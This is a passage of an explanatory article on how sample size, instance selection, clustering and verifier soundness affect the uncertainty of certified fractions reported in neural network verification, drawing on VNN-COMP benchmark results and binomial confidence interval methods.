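# Statistical uncertainty and sample size in reported neural network verification results

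## What a certified fraction measures and what can make it vary

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained neural network behaves as specified on every input in some region. Most of the work deals with image classifiers, which compute a score for each class from an image's pixel values and predict the class with the highest score. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs often change their prediction when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and a verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given image has none nearby.

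A verifier works on one problem at a time, so papers report the certified fraction, which is the share of a list of problems, often one or two hundred, on which the proof succeeded. Authors use it to rank verifiers and methods of training networks, frequently based on differences of a few percentage points.

### One instance and its three outcomes

The unit of counting is the instance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define it as a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The property is usually local robustness. Take an image x₀ with the correct label y₀, and a radius ε. In the form that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give it, the network f is locally robust at x₀ if

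for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxⱼ f(x′)[j] = y₀

Here f(x′)[j] is the score for class j, and ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. In words, no perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most ε changes the label. A common radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if none is within two steps of either end of the scale, the region contains 5 to the power 3,072 digital images. That is too many to test one by one, which is why the field needs proofs.

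The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at x₀ exactly when the smallest margin in the region is positive. Finding that minimum is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take impractically long on some networks.

A verifier ends in one of three ways. It reports "verified" if it has proved the property, and "falsified" if it has found a counterexample, which is an input in the region that breaks the property. It gives no answer if it runs out of time or memory, or if its method is too weak. Many result files write "unsat" for verified and "sat" for falsified, because the standard file format describes the counterexample, and a proof shows that nothing satisfies that description.

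Suppose a verifier receives ten images. It proves that the network is robust on six, finds a counterexample for one and runs out of time on three. The certified fraction is 60%, and the solved fraction, which counts both proofs and counterexamples, is 70%. The network may or may not be robust on the three unanswered images, so it is robust on between 60% and 90% of the ten.

### The competition and its figures

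Much of the published data comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A VNN-COMP benchmark is a set of related instances, for example one classifier with 100 images. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in total. Benchmarks ranged from 6 to 1,080 instances, but only the largest had more than 200, and half had 62 or fewer. In a benchmark of 62 instances, a change in one result moves the certified fraction by 1.6 percentage points.

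Limited computing time keeps the lists short. A benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and the rules cap the sum of these limits at six hours, though two benchmarks in 2026 went over. The largest benchmark allows 20 seconds per instance, while the smallest allows an average of an hour.

The table compares the invented example with three results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won every year since 2021. The fractions are calculated from their counts.

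| Benchmark | Instances | Verified | Falsified | No answer | Certified fraction | Solved fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 63.5% | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0% | 80% |
| safeNLP (classified sentences) | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 38.7% | 100% |

The certified fraction counts only proofs, while the solved fraction also counts counterexamples. The CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign benchmarks have the same solved fraction, but the verifier proved nothing on one of them. The two measures are easy to confuse because authors use the word "verified" loosely. In the competition report, α,β-CROWN has 3,164 "instances verified" out of 3,373 in the main track, but that total includes 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its solved fraction is therefore 94%, and its certified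 fraction is 59%.

The solved fraction suits a comparison of verifiers, because a counterexample is as good an answer as a proof, and the competition awards ten points for either. The certified fraction depends on both the strength of the verifier and the robustness of the network. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran three GPU-based verifiers on 25 networks trained on handwritten digits and 25 trained on CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each network and the same radius throughout. At least one verifier solved 92% of the digit instances and 95% of the CIFAR-10 instances, but 87% of the digit instances ended in a proof, compared with 4% of the CIFAR-10 instances. The verifiers did about equally well on both sets, but the CIFAR-10 networks were not robust at that radius.

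The certified fraction also depends on which images the denominator includes. Papers on training usually report certified accuracy, which Kaulen and colleagues define as the fraction of a test set on which the network is provably robust. A misclassified image counts as a failure under this definition, since the property is false at x₀ itself. König notes that the benchmarks of the 2022 competition left misclassified images out. If a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and a verifier proves it robust on 60 of those 80, the certified fraction is 60% by the first convention and 75% by the second.

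### How a verifier reaches an answer

Most leading verifiers prove properties by branch and bound. The bounding step computes a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin in the region. If that bound is positive, the property holds. Often it is negative only because the calculation was coarse, so the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part again. It can split the input region in half or split on a single unit inside the network. The usual unit, a ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once the verifier has fixed which of the two happens, the unit is linear and the bounds tighten. Suppose the first bound is −0.3 and the two halves give +0.1 and −0.05. The first half needs no more work. The verifier splits the second again, gets +0.02 and +0.04, and has a proof made of three pieces. A hard instance can need an enormous number of pieces,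 because each split may double the work. Verifiers process the pieces in large batches on graphics processors (GPUs), and how far the search gets before the time limit depends on the order of the splits and the speed of the machine.

Most counterexamples come from falsification attacks. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the region, computes the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, takes a small step that way, and moves back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the region. It repeats this for some number of steps, then restarts from another random point. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the input and checking the label, but a failed attack does not prove that the region contains no counterexample. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016)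 trained a network to resist one attack, and it looked more robust under that attack but no better under a second one.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competitor, runs PGD and then computes bounds without branching, so its results show what each part contributes. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each falsified 33 instances. α,β-CROWN also verified 127, while SuperSimple verified none, partly because the proposers had removed images that simple bounding could verify. On SoundnessBench, where the designers planted counterexamples that PGD tends to miss, SuperSimple falsified none of the 60 instances and α,β-CROWN falsified 45.

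### The proof and the statistic

Each "verified" result is a mathematical claim about one region around one image and involves no probability. If the verifier is sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true, then no input in that region changes the label, and more data would not make this more certain.

Soundness is an assumption about software, however, and the competition can only partly check it. False counterexamples are easy to expose, but a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the answer is known in advance. In 2026, a verifier called ACT reported verifying all 200 instances of a benchmark of vision transformers (a newer type of image network), while α,β-CROWN verified 123. No tool produced a counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT received full points. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out instances on which a strong attack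 succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. On two other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. ACT's 100% may reflect a real advance or a bug, and statistical analysis of the count cannot distinguish between them.

Grant soundness, and the certified fraction is a count of true statements. As a description of the list it is exact. It turns into an estimate as soon as somebody uses it to speak of images outside the list. Bastani and colleagues kept the two levels apart. They define the robustness of a network at one image, ρ(f, x), as the smallest radius at which some perturbation changes the label. Only then do they bring in a population D of images, and define the adversarial frequency

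φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε], with x drawn at random from D

Researchers don't have the whole population, so they estimate φ by the share of a sample with ρ(f, x) ≤ ε. In practice, the sample is the test set. The estimate assumes that the test images are independent draws from D.

A certified fraction estimates a slightly different quantity, the probability p that the verifier proves the property for a random image within the time limit. A sound verifier proves only what is true, so p is at most 1 − φ(f, ε). Part of the gap comes from images on which the network is robust but the verifier stopped without a proof, and there can be enough of these to reverse a comparison between networks. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks, one a wider version of the other, on which α,β-CROWN attempted 10,000 test images at ε = 2/255 with 1,000 seconds for each. The narrower network had a certified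 accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% timeouts, and the wider one 60.28% with 14.33%. If the networks were robust on every image that timed out, their robust accuracies would be 72.62% and 74.61%. The narrower network is clearly easier to certify, but the wider one may be more robust. A stronger verifier or a longer time limit might show which is more robust, but testing more images would not.

### Three questions, three sources of variation

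Write Y(i, r, s) = 1 if the verifier proves instance i in run r on a network trained with seed s, and 0 otherwise. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A paper that verifies n instances once, on one network, reports

certified fraction = (1/n) · [Y(1, r, s) + Y(2, r, s) + … + Y(n, r, s)]

Readers put this figure to three uses, and what they need to know about its uncertainty differs with each.

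When the question is how a verifier did on a particular list of instances, the instances and the network are fixed and only the run r can change. The count from a single run answers the question for that run. A second run may give a different count, because attacks start from random points and because a small difference in speed can decide whether the verifier finishes an instance within the time limit. Only borderline instances, which the verifier solves in some runs and not in others, can change the count, so a benchmark without any gives the same count in every run.

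*How would the verifier do on new instances?* For this question, the list is a sample, and the fraction varies mainly because of which instances i are drawn. Another 200 photographs from the same collection would include a different number of hard ones, so the fraction would change even if the verifier behaved identically every time. An ordinary confidence interval, a range computed to cover the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, addresses this question.

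*How good is this training method?* The network in a paper is only one of many that the method could produce. For this question, the most important source of variation is the training seed s. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) is the usual reference in machine learning for the distinction between judging a trained classifier and judging the algorithm that produced it. Certified fractions can vary widely between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points at one radius among ten digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Verifying one of those networks on ten thousand images instead of a hundred would measure its certified fraction very precisely, but would reveal almost nothing about the next network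 trained the same way.

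## The confidence interval around one certified fraction

Suppose a verifier proves 60 of 100 instances, and a reader wants to know what share of similar instances it would prove. The best single guess is 60%, but another 100 instances might well have produced 55 or 66 proofs. A confidence interval puts a range around the guess. There are several formulas for calculating it, which agree closely for mid-range percentages but differ widely near 0% and 100%.

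### The binomial model

Draw n instances independently and at random from some population, and run the verifier once on each. As before, p is the probability that the verifier proves a randomly drawn instance within the time limit. The number of proofs K then follows the binomial distribution,

Pr[K = k] = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k instances out of n. The instances need not be equally hard, but the model does need random and independent draws, which many benchmarks lack.

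The standard error follows in two steps. Each result is 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise, so it has mean p and variance p − p² = p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so K has variance np(1 − p), and the certified fraction p̂ = K/n has standard deviation

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a certified fraction of p = 60% measured on n = 100 instances, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. It is largest at p = 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many instances.

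### Three formulas

For large n the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution, which has 95% of its mass within z = 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The standard error depends on p, which nobody knows, so the usual textbook interval puts the observed fraction in its place:

Wald: p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 60 proofs out of 100, this gives 60% ± 9.6 points, or 50.4–69.6%.

Substituting the observed fraction for p makes the interval unreliable when p is near 0% or 100%. Suppose p is 95%, but a sample of 100 inputs happens to yield 99 proofs. The estimated standard error is then 1.0 points instead of 2.2, and the interval runs from 97.0% to 101.0%, which excludes the true value and includes impossible values above 100%.

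The coverage of an interval is the share of repeated samples in which it contains p, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated it exactly for the Wald interval and found that it varies erratically. At n = 100 the coverage is 95.2% if p is 10.6%, but 91.1% if p is 10.7%. The drop occurs because K takes only whole values. Six proofs out of 100 give a Wald interval with an upper end of 10.65%, which contains the first value of p but not the second, and samples with six proofs make up about 4% of the total. Larger samples do not reliably help. At p = 0.5% the coverage climbs to 94.5% at n = 591 and falls to 79.2% at n = 592.

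E. B. Wilson had published a better method long before, in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (1927). Take each candidate value of p in turn, compute the standard error that this value implies, and keep the candidate if the observed fraction lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. A candidate of 50% implies a standard error of 5 points, which puts the observed 60% two standard errors away, so 50% is out. A candidate of 50.2% is just in. Solving the quadratic equation for the two boundary values gives

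Wilson: (k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

Since z²/2 is about 1.92, the centre is roughly the certified fraction after adding two proofs and two failures to the count. This pulls the interval towards 50%, by a lot when n is small and hardly at all when n is large. The term z²/(4n) keeps the width above zero even when p̂ is 0 or 1. The Agresti–Coull interval, a popular shortcut, adds exactly two of each and then applies the Wald formula. For 62 out of 104, it gives 50.2–69.0%, while Wilson gives an almost identical 50.2–69.1%.

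C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson did without the normal distribution altogether in *The Use of Confidence or Fiducial Limits Illustrated in the Case of the Binomial* (1934). Their limits L and U solve

Clopper–Pearson: Pr[K ≥ k | p = L] = 0.025 and Pr[K ≤ k | p = U] = 0.025

Software computes L as the 2.5% quantile of the distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1), and U as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). The coverage of this interval never falls below 95% for any p and n. The interval is wider as a result, because whole-number counts rarely allow a tail of exactly 2.5% and the method always errs toward higher coverage. If p were 50%, the probability of 60 or more proofs out of 100 would be 2.8%, so the Clopper–Pearson interval includes 50%, although Wilson's approximation excludes it.

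| Proofs out of 100 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1–15.9% | 5.5–17.4% | 4.9–17.6% |
| 60 | 50.4–69.6% | 50.2–69.1% | 49.7–69.7% |
| 95 | 90.7–99.3% | 88.8–97.8% | 88.7–98.4% |
| 100 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% | 96.4–100% |

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless guaranteed coverage is required. For n up to 40, they recommend Wilson's interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval. Above 40, they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval because it is very similar to these two and simpler. It is a little wider, though. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, compared five intervals and found that Agresti–Coull was always the longest on average.

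In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make the same argument about language model benchmarks, which also often have only tens or hundreds of questions. They object to intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), the theorem behind the normal approximation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 data sets of each size for every rate, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval did well, and so did a Bayesian interval that takes the middle 95% of the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). They concede that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can tell in advance how large n must be, and that the better formulas take one line of code.

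For verification results, the objection matters most when the certified fraction is close to 0% or 100%. At 60 out of 100, the Wald and Wilson limits differ by about half a point at most, on an interval 19 points wide, so reporting the Wald interval is not misleading. At 95 out of 100, the lower Wald limit is almost two points too high.

### How wide the interval is

The next table gives Wilson 95% intervals for three observed fractions, with the width in percentage points in brackets.

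| Instances | 10% proved | 60% proved | 95% proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5–17.4% (11.9) | 50.2–69.1% (18.9) | 88.8–97.8% (9.0) |
| 200 | 6.6–14.9% (8.4) | 53.1–66.5% (13.5) | 91.0–97.3% (6.2) |
| 1,000 | 8.3–12.0% (3.7) | 56.9–63.0% (6.1) | 93.5–96.2% (2.7) |
| 10,000 | 9.4–10.6% (1.2) | 59.0–61.0% (1.9) | 94.6–95.4% (0.9) |

If a paper reports a certified fraction of 60% on 200 instances, the confidence interval for p is about 13 points wide. Using 10,000 instances takes fifty times the work and makes the interval about a seventh as wide. Intervals are shorter and lopsided near 0% and 100%. For a certified fraction of 95% on 200 instances, the interval extends 4.0 points down and 2.3 points up, because there is more room below 95% than above it.

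The 95% describes how often the procedure produces an interval containing p over repeated samples. Only a Bayesian interval can be read as having a 95% probability of containing p, and it requires a prior assumption about p. The table also applies to only one verifier at a time. When two verifiers are run on the same instances, their results depend on the same random sample, so checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them.

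### A hundred proofs out of a hundred

When a verifier proves every instance, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 100%. Taken literally, this means the verifier would certainly prove every further instance, which a hundred successes cannot establish. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, fails in the same way because every sample drawn from a hundred proofs contains only proofs. At n = 100, the Wald interval has a milder problem when the verifier proves 97 to 99 instances, because its upper limit is then above 100%.

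The Clopper–Pearson limit is easy to find by hand in this case. The probability of 100 proofs in a row is p^100, so the lower limit solves L^100 = 0.025:

L = 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 96.4%

If the verifier failed on 3.6% of the population, a list of 100 instances would still show no failure about one time in forty. When all n instances are proved, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is close to 1 − 3.7/n, which gives 98.2% for 200 proofs out of 200 and 99.6% for 1,000 out of 1,000.

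The same calculation applies when a verifier proves no instances. In the competition's previous edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a verifier called CORA proved none of the 200 instances in the CIFAR-100 benchmark. The Clopper–Pearson interval for its p runs from 0% to 1.8%.

Wilson's interval is less reliable at these extremes. A single failure in 100 gives it an upper limit of 99.82%, so if p is just above that value, every list with a failure gives an interval that excludes p. Brown and colleagues put the coverage there at 83.8% for large n and suggest a modified interval for counts within two or three of either end. Clopper–Pearson has no such dip, and its extra width hardly matters there, so it is the safer choice when a verifier proves everything or nothing.

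### The gap left by unanswered instances

All these intervals are about p. Readers often care more about r, the share of regions in which the network is truly robust. If the verifier is sound,

p ≤ r ≤ 1 − c

where c is the probability that the verifier finds a counterexample. The distance between the two bounds is the probability of getting no answer.

This gap can be much larger than the sampling error. The 2025 CIFAR-100 benchmark used 100 randomly selected test images for each of two networks, filtered as in 2026, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 instances robust, falsified 29 and left 71 unresolved. The truly robust share of these instances is therefore between 50% and 85.5%, before accounting for sampling error.

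Of the 129 instances with an answer, 78% ended in a proof. It would be a mistake to apply that percentage to the other 71, which may split differently because both the attack and the search for a proof failed on them.

Sampling error widens the range at both ends. The lower Wilson limit for 100 out of 200 is 43.1%, and the upper limit for the 171 instances without a counterexample is 89.7%. Each limit fails in about 2.5% of samples, so the range from 43.1% to 89.7% covers r in at least about 95% of samples. Unanswered instances account for 35.5 of its 46.6 percentage points. With a hundred times as many images and the same proportions, the range would still be 49.3% to 86.0%. For the narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks tested on 10,000 images, the sampling margin is only 0.9 points either way, while timeouts account for 6.58 points.

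The lower bound also depends on the verifier's soundness, which confidence intervals do not account for. A tool called NNV reported proofs on 190 of the same 200 instances, giving a Wilson interval of 91.0–97.3%. But α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 instances, so at most 85.5% of the list can be robust, which is below the entire interval. When the organisers allowed for rounding errors of one millionth in checking counterexamples, they marked 19 of NNV's proofs as incorrect. NNV includes a method for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may partly explain the errors.

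### Certificates with their own error probability

For some methods a small chance of a false certificate is part of the design. The best known is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They start from an ordinary network f and build a new classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f predicts most often on copies of x with random Gaussian noise added to the pixel values. A small change to x barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so if one class wins by a wide margin, no small change can overturn the result. Cohen and colleagues prove that if f predicts the winning class with probability at least a > 1/2, then the prediction of g is constant within the radius

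R = σ · Φ⁻¹(a)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Nobody can compute the winning probability exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 more to count how often that class comes up. It then sets a to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit from this count, which fails with probability at most α = 0.001. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. If the class wins on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the limit is about 98.9%, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is about 0.57. If all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), the same formula as for a hundred proofs out of a hundred, and the radius is 3.81σ, the largest the procedure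 can certify with this sample size and α.

The certified fraction now has two sources of error. The noise may cause the procedure to give a wrong result for a given image, with probability at most 0.1%, and the images are a sample, as they are for a conventional verifier. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5. If we treat this as 245 out of 500, the Wilson interval is 44.6–53.4%.

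The layers combine simply when the question concerns the whole population of images. Let r be the share on which g is truly correct and robust at the chosen radius, and q the probability that the procedure certifies a random image. A robust image receives a certificate with probability at most 1, and any other image with probability at most α. Hence

q ≤ r + α(1 − r), which gives r ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α)

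The binomial interval for q already includes the noise, because the noise is drawn anew for each image. The only remaining correction, for false certificates, moves the lower limit from 44.64% to 44.59%. The first layer of uncertainty is therefore negligible for this question.

Cohen and colleagues work out the other case, where the list of m images is fixed and only the noise varies. If the procedure certifies Y of them, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the truly robust share of the list is at least

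[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) · ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α)

With their figures and ρ = 0.025, this comes to 48.3%. Errors from the noise therefore lower the 49% by at most 0.7 points, while the sampling margin is 4.4 points in each direction.

The first layer matters more to somebody who relies on every certificate. If 255 of the 500 images are not truly robust, the probability that at least one of them gets a false certificate can be as high as 1 − 0.999^255, or 22.5%. Setting α to 0.001/500 for each image would reduce the chance of any false certificate to at most 0.1%. The largest possible radius would fall only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. Reducing the second layer requires more images. At 110 seconds per ImageNet image, the 500 images took about 15 hours of computing, and halving the sampling margin would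 require four times as many images, or about 61 hours.

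## How the choice of instances limits what the interval means

The interval of 50–69% for 60 proofs out of 100 estimates the fraction that could be proved in a wider population, including instances that nobody has run. It assumes that the 100 instances are independent random draws from that population, and it is of little use to a reader who does not know which population that is. The digits people write on cheques, the 10,000 images of a test set and the test images on which a simple verifier fails are different populations, and one network can have a different certified fraction on each. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can support, treats a score as an estimate of a model's expected error only where similar conditions hold.

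Some verification benchmarks come close to a random sample from a defined pool. According to the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the proposers of safeNLP built an input region around each positive sentence in two data sets and drew 1,080 of the resulting problems at random. α,β-CROWN verified 418 of the benchmark's instances in 2026, and the Wilson interval of 35.8–41.6% is a reasonable estimate of the share it would verify in the whole pool.

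### The first hundred images in the file

A common shortcut is to verify the first 100 images of a test set. One benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) consists of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, minus those that the network misclassifies. Taking the first images is as good as a random draw if the file is in random order.

The test images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are not in random order. Half of the 10,000 images come from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students, whose writing is harder to read. In *The MNIST Database*, the collection's documentation, LeCun, Cortes and Burges write that the first 5,000 test images come from the employees' half and are "cleaner and easier than the last 5000". If that is right, a network should do better on the first hundred images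 than on the test set as a whole.

The documentation swaps the two halves of the MNIST test set. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced every MNIST image to its source. They found that students wrote the first 5,001 test images, which seem to be in random order, and that 48 Census employees wrote the remaining 4,999, which are still in their original sequence. The first hundred images are therefore a reasonable sample of the students' digits but include none of the employees'. If the employees' cleaner digits are easier to certify, which seems likely, using only the first hundred images understates the certified fraction for the full test set.

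Using more images from the same half does not help. Suppose a verifier can prove robustness for 50% of the students' digits and 70% of the employees', or 60% overall. The first 5,000 images would give an estimate near 50% with a margin of 1.4 points, so the interval would exclude the overall rate of 60%. A hundred consecutive images from the second half would be even worse, because the employees contributed 104 digits each on average and the block might represent the handwriting of one or two people.

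An easy remedy is to choose the images with a random number generator and publish its seed. This also keeps papers from sharing the same sampling error. If every paper uses the first hundred images, and those happen to be easier or harder to verify than most, all the results are skewed in the same direction and averaging them does not remove the error.

### Lists filtered for difficulty

If a benchmark's proposers remove part of the test set before sampling at random, the interval describes only the images that remain. For the 2022 CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks (TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes), the proposers discarded misclassified images, images on which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts succeeded, and images that CROWN, a fast bounding method without branching, could verify. They then drew the instances at random from the rest. The table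 gives the shares of test images they reported for each network at a radius of 1/255, along with the remainder, calculated by subtraction.

| Network | Correctly classified | Withstands the attack | Verified by CROWN | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 small | 51.61% | 37.92% | 20.14% | 17.78% |
| CIFAR-100 medium | 54.57% | 40.42% | 29.08% | 11.34% |
| CIFAR-100 large | 53.24% | 39.31% | 29.89% | 9.42% |
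| CIFAR-100 super | 53.95% | 38.83% | 27.53% | 11.30% |
| TinyImageNet medium | 35.04% | 21.85% | 13.51% | 8.34% |

For the medium CIFAR-100 network, the benchmark represents about a ninth of the test set. Write C for the share that CROWN verifies, A for the share that withstands the attack, and s for the share of the filtered images that a stronger verifier proves. If the stronger verifier also proves everything that CROWN does, then

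certified accuracy = C + (A − C) · s

A verifier that proves half of the filtered images has a certified accuracy of 29.08% + 11.34% × 0.5, or 34.75%. A perfect score on the benchmark would raise the certified accuracy to 40.42%.

The current version of the benchmark keeps the medium and large networks. It still excludes instances that CROWN can verify, but it includes some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the list, to help expose unsound verifiers. α,β-CROWN's 2026 score of 63.5% on this list cannot be an estimate of certified accuracy, because misclassification or the attack rules out about 60% of the test images for both networks. If 36 of the 200 instances are attackable, the verifier proved 127 of the other 164, and the formula gives a rough estimate of 37.5% for the two networks' average certified accuracy.

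Filtering can make an estimate of certified accuracy more precise if the paper reports A and C. Suppose a verifier proves 50 of 100 filtered images for the medium network. The Wilson interval for s is 40.4–59.6%, which the formula converts to 33.7–35.8% for certified accuracy, an interval about two points wide. A hundred images drawn from the whole test set would give an interval about 18 points wide. With the filter, the slow verifier doesn't run on images whose result is already known.

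The vision transformer benchmark does not allow this conversion. Its proposers removed nearly all the images that an attack with 1,000 restarts could break, as well as those that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. Kaulen and colleagues report the two networks' ordinary accuracies, 59.78% and 62.21%, but not the shares of images that the filter removed. α,β-CROWN verified 123 of 200 instances, and this rate therefore applies only to the images that remained after filtering.

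Other benchmark proposers adjust the radius instead of discarding images. For each image in the OVAL21 benchmark, they searched for the largest radius at which an attack failed and the smallest at which a simple bounding method failed to prove robustness. They then set the radius two-thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger. For the SRI ResNet benchmarks, they set each image's radius to 0.7 times the smallest at which an attack succeeded, with the search capped at 0.005. Because the radius varies by image, the percentage of images proved robust does not estimate certified accuracy at any single radius.

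The SAT ReLU benchmark has 50 instances built to be true and 50 built to be false, so a perfect verifier would certify exactly 50% of them. Choices like this make sense for comparing verifiers, since an instance that every tool solves does not distinguish them, but they make the percentages poor descriptions of networks.

### Several instances from one image

The traffic-sign benchmark uses three randomly drawn images for each of three networks and tests each image at five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15). This gives 45 instances but only nine image draws. The five results for an image are not independent, because a counterexample at radius 3 is also a counterexample at every larger radius.

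To see what this does to the standard error, take k clusters of m instances each, so that n = km. Each result has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between two results from the same cluster, and assume that different clusters are independent. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

Var(cluster total) = m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up k clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the certified fraction:

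Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the usual binomial variance, and the second is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent instances that would provide the same information. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 45 instances provide as much information as about 13 independent ones.

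α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 in 2026. Treated as independent, they give a Wilson interval of 66.2–89.1% for the solved fraction. With the effective sample size, the interval is 53.1–93.4%, almost twice as wide.

The value 0.6 is only an illustration, and the true correlation depends on the images, the networks and the verifier. The next table shows how much the correlation matters for four benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list the numbers of networks, specifications and instances for the traffic-sign, malware and CORA benchmarks. The fourth benchmark, MNIST, is from 2022.

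| Benchmark | Instances | Clusters | Effective size, ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 45 | 9 images | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 90 | 15 images | 45 | 23 | 15 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 50 specifications | 107 | 68 | 50 |
| CORA (three image collections) | 180 | 60 specifications | 129 | 82 | 60 |

In the MNIST benchmark, each image appears six times, on three networks at two radii. The CORA benchmark has three networks for each image dataset, each trained by a different method. An image that is hard to certify on an ordinarily trained network may be easy on one trained for robustness, so the correlation between an image's results on the CORA networks could be low.

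The formula also assumes the same p for every instance, which is false when the radii range from 1 to 15. It is safer to compute the share of each image's instances that the verifier solved, then divide the standard deviation of these k shares by √k. With nine images, the multiplier for a 95% interval should be 2.31 (from the t distribution) instead of 1.96. The competition publishes its results instance by instance, so anybody can do this. A claim about traffic-sign networks in general would have much weaker support, because it would rest on three networks.

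Large clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation is small. Suppose a researcher verifies all 4,999 digits by the Census employees and wants to predict the result for new writers. With 104 digits per writer and a within-writer correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 6.2, so the digits give about as much information as 810 independent ones.

### Drawing from a test set of limited size

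The binomial formula assumes draws from an unlimited population, or draws with replacement. A test set has a fixed number N of images, and researchers do not use the same one twice. Each proof they draw leaves one fewer in the pool, which makes any two results slightly negatively correlated, with ρ = −1/(N − 1). If we treat the whole sample as one cluster of size n, the design effect becomes

1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1) = (N − n)/(N − 1)

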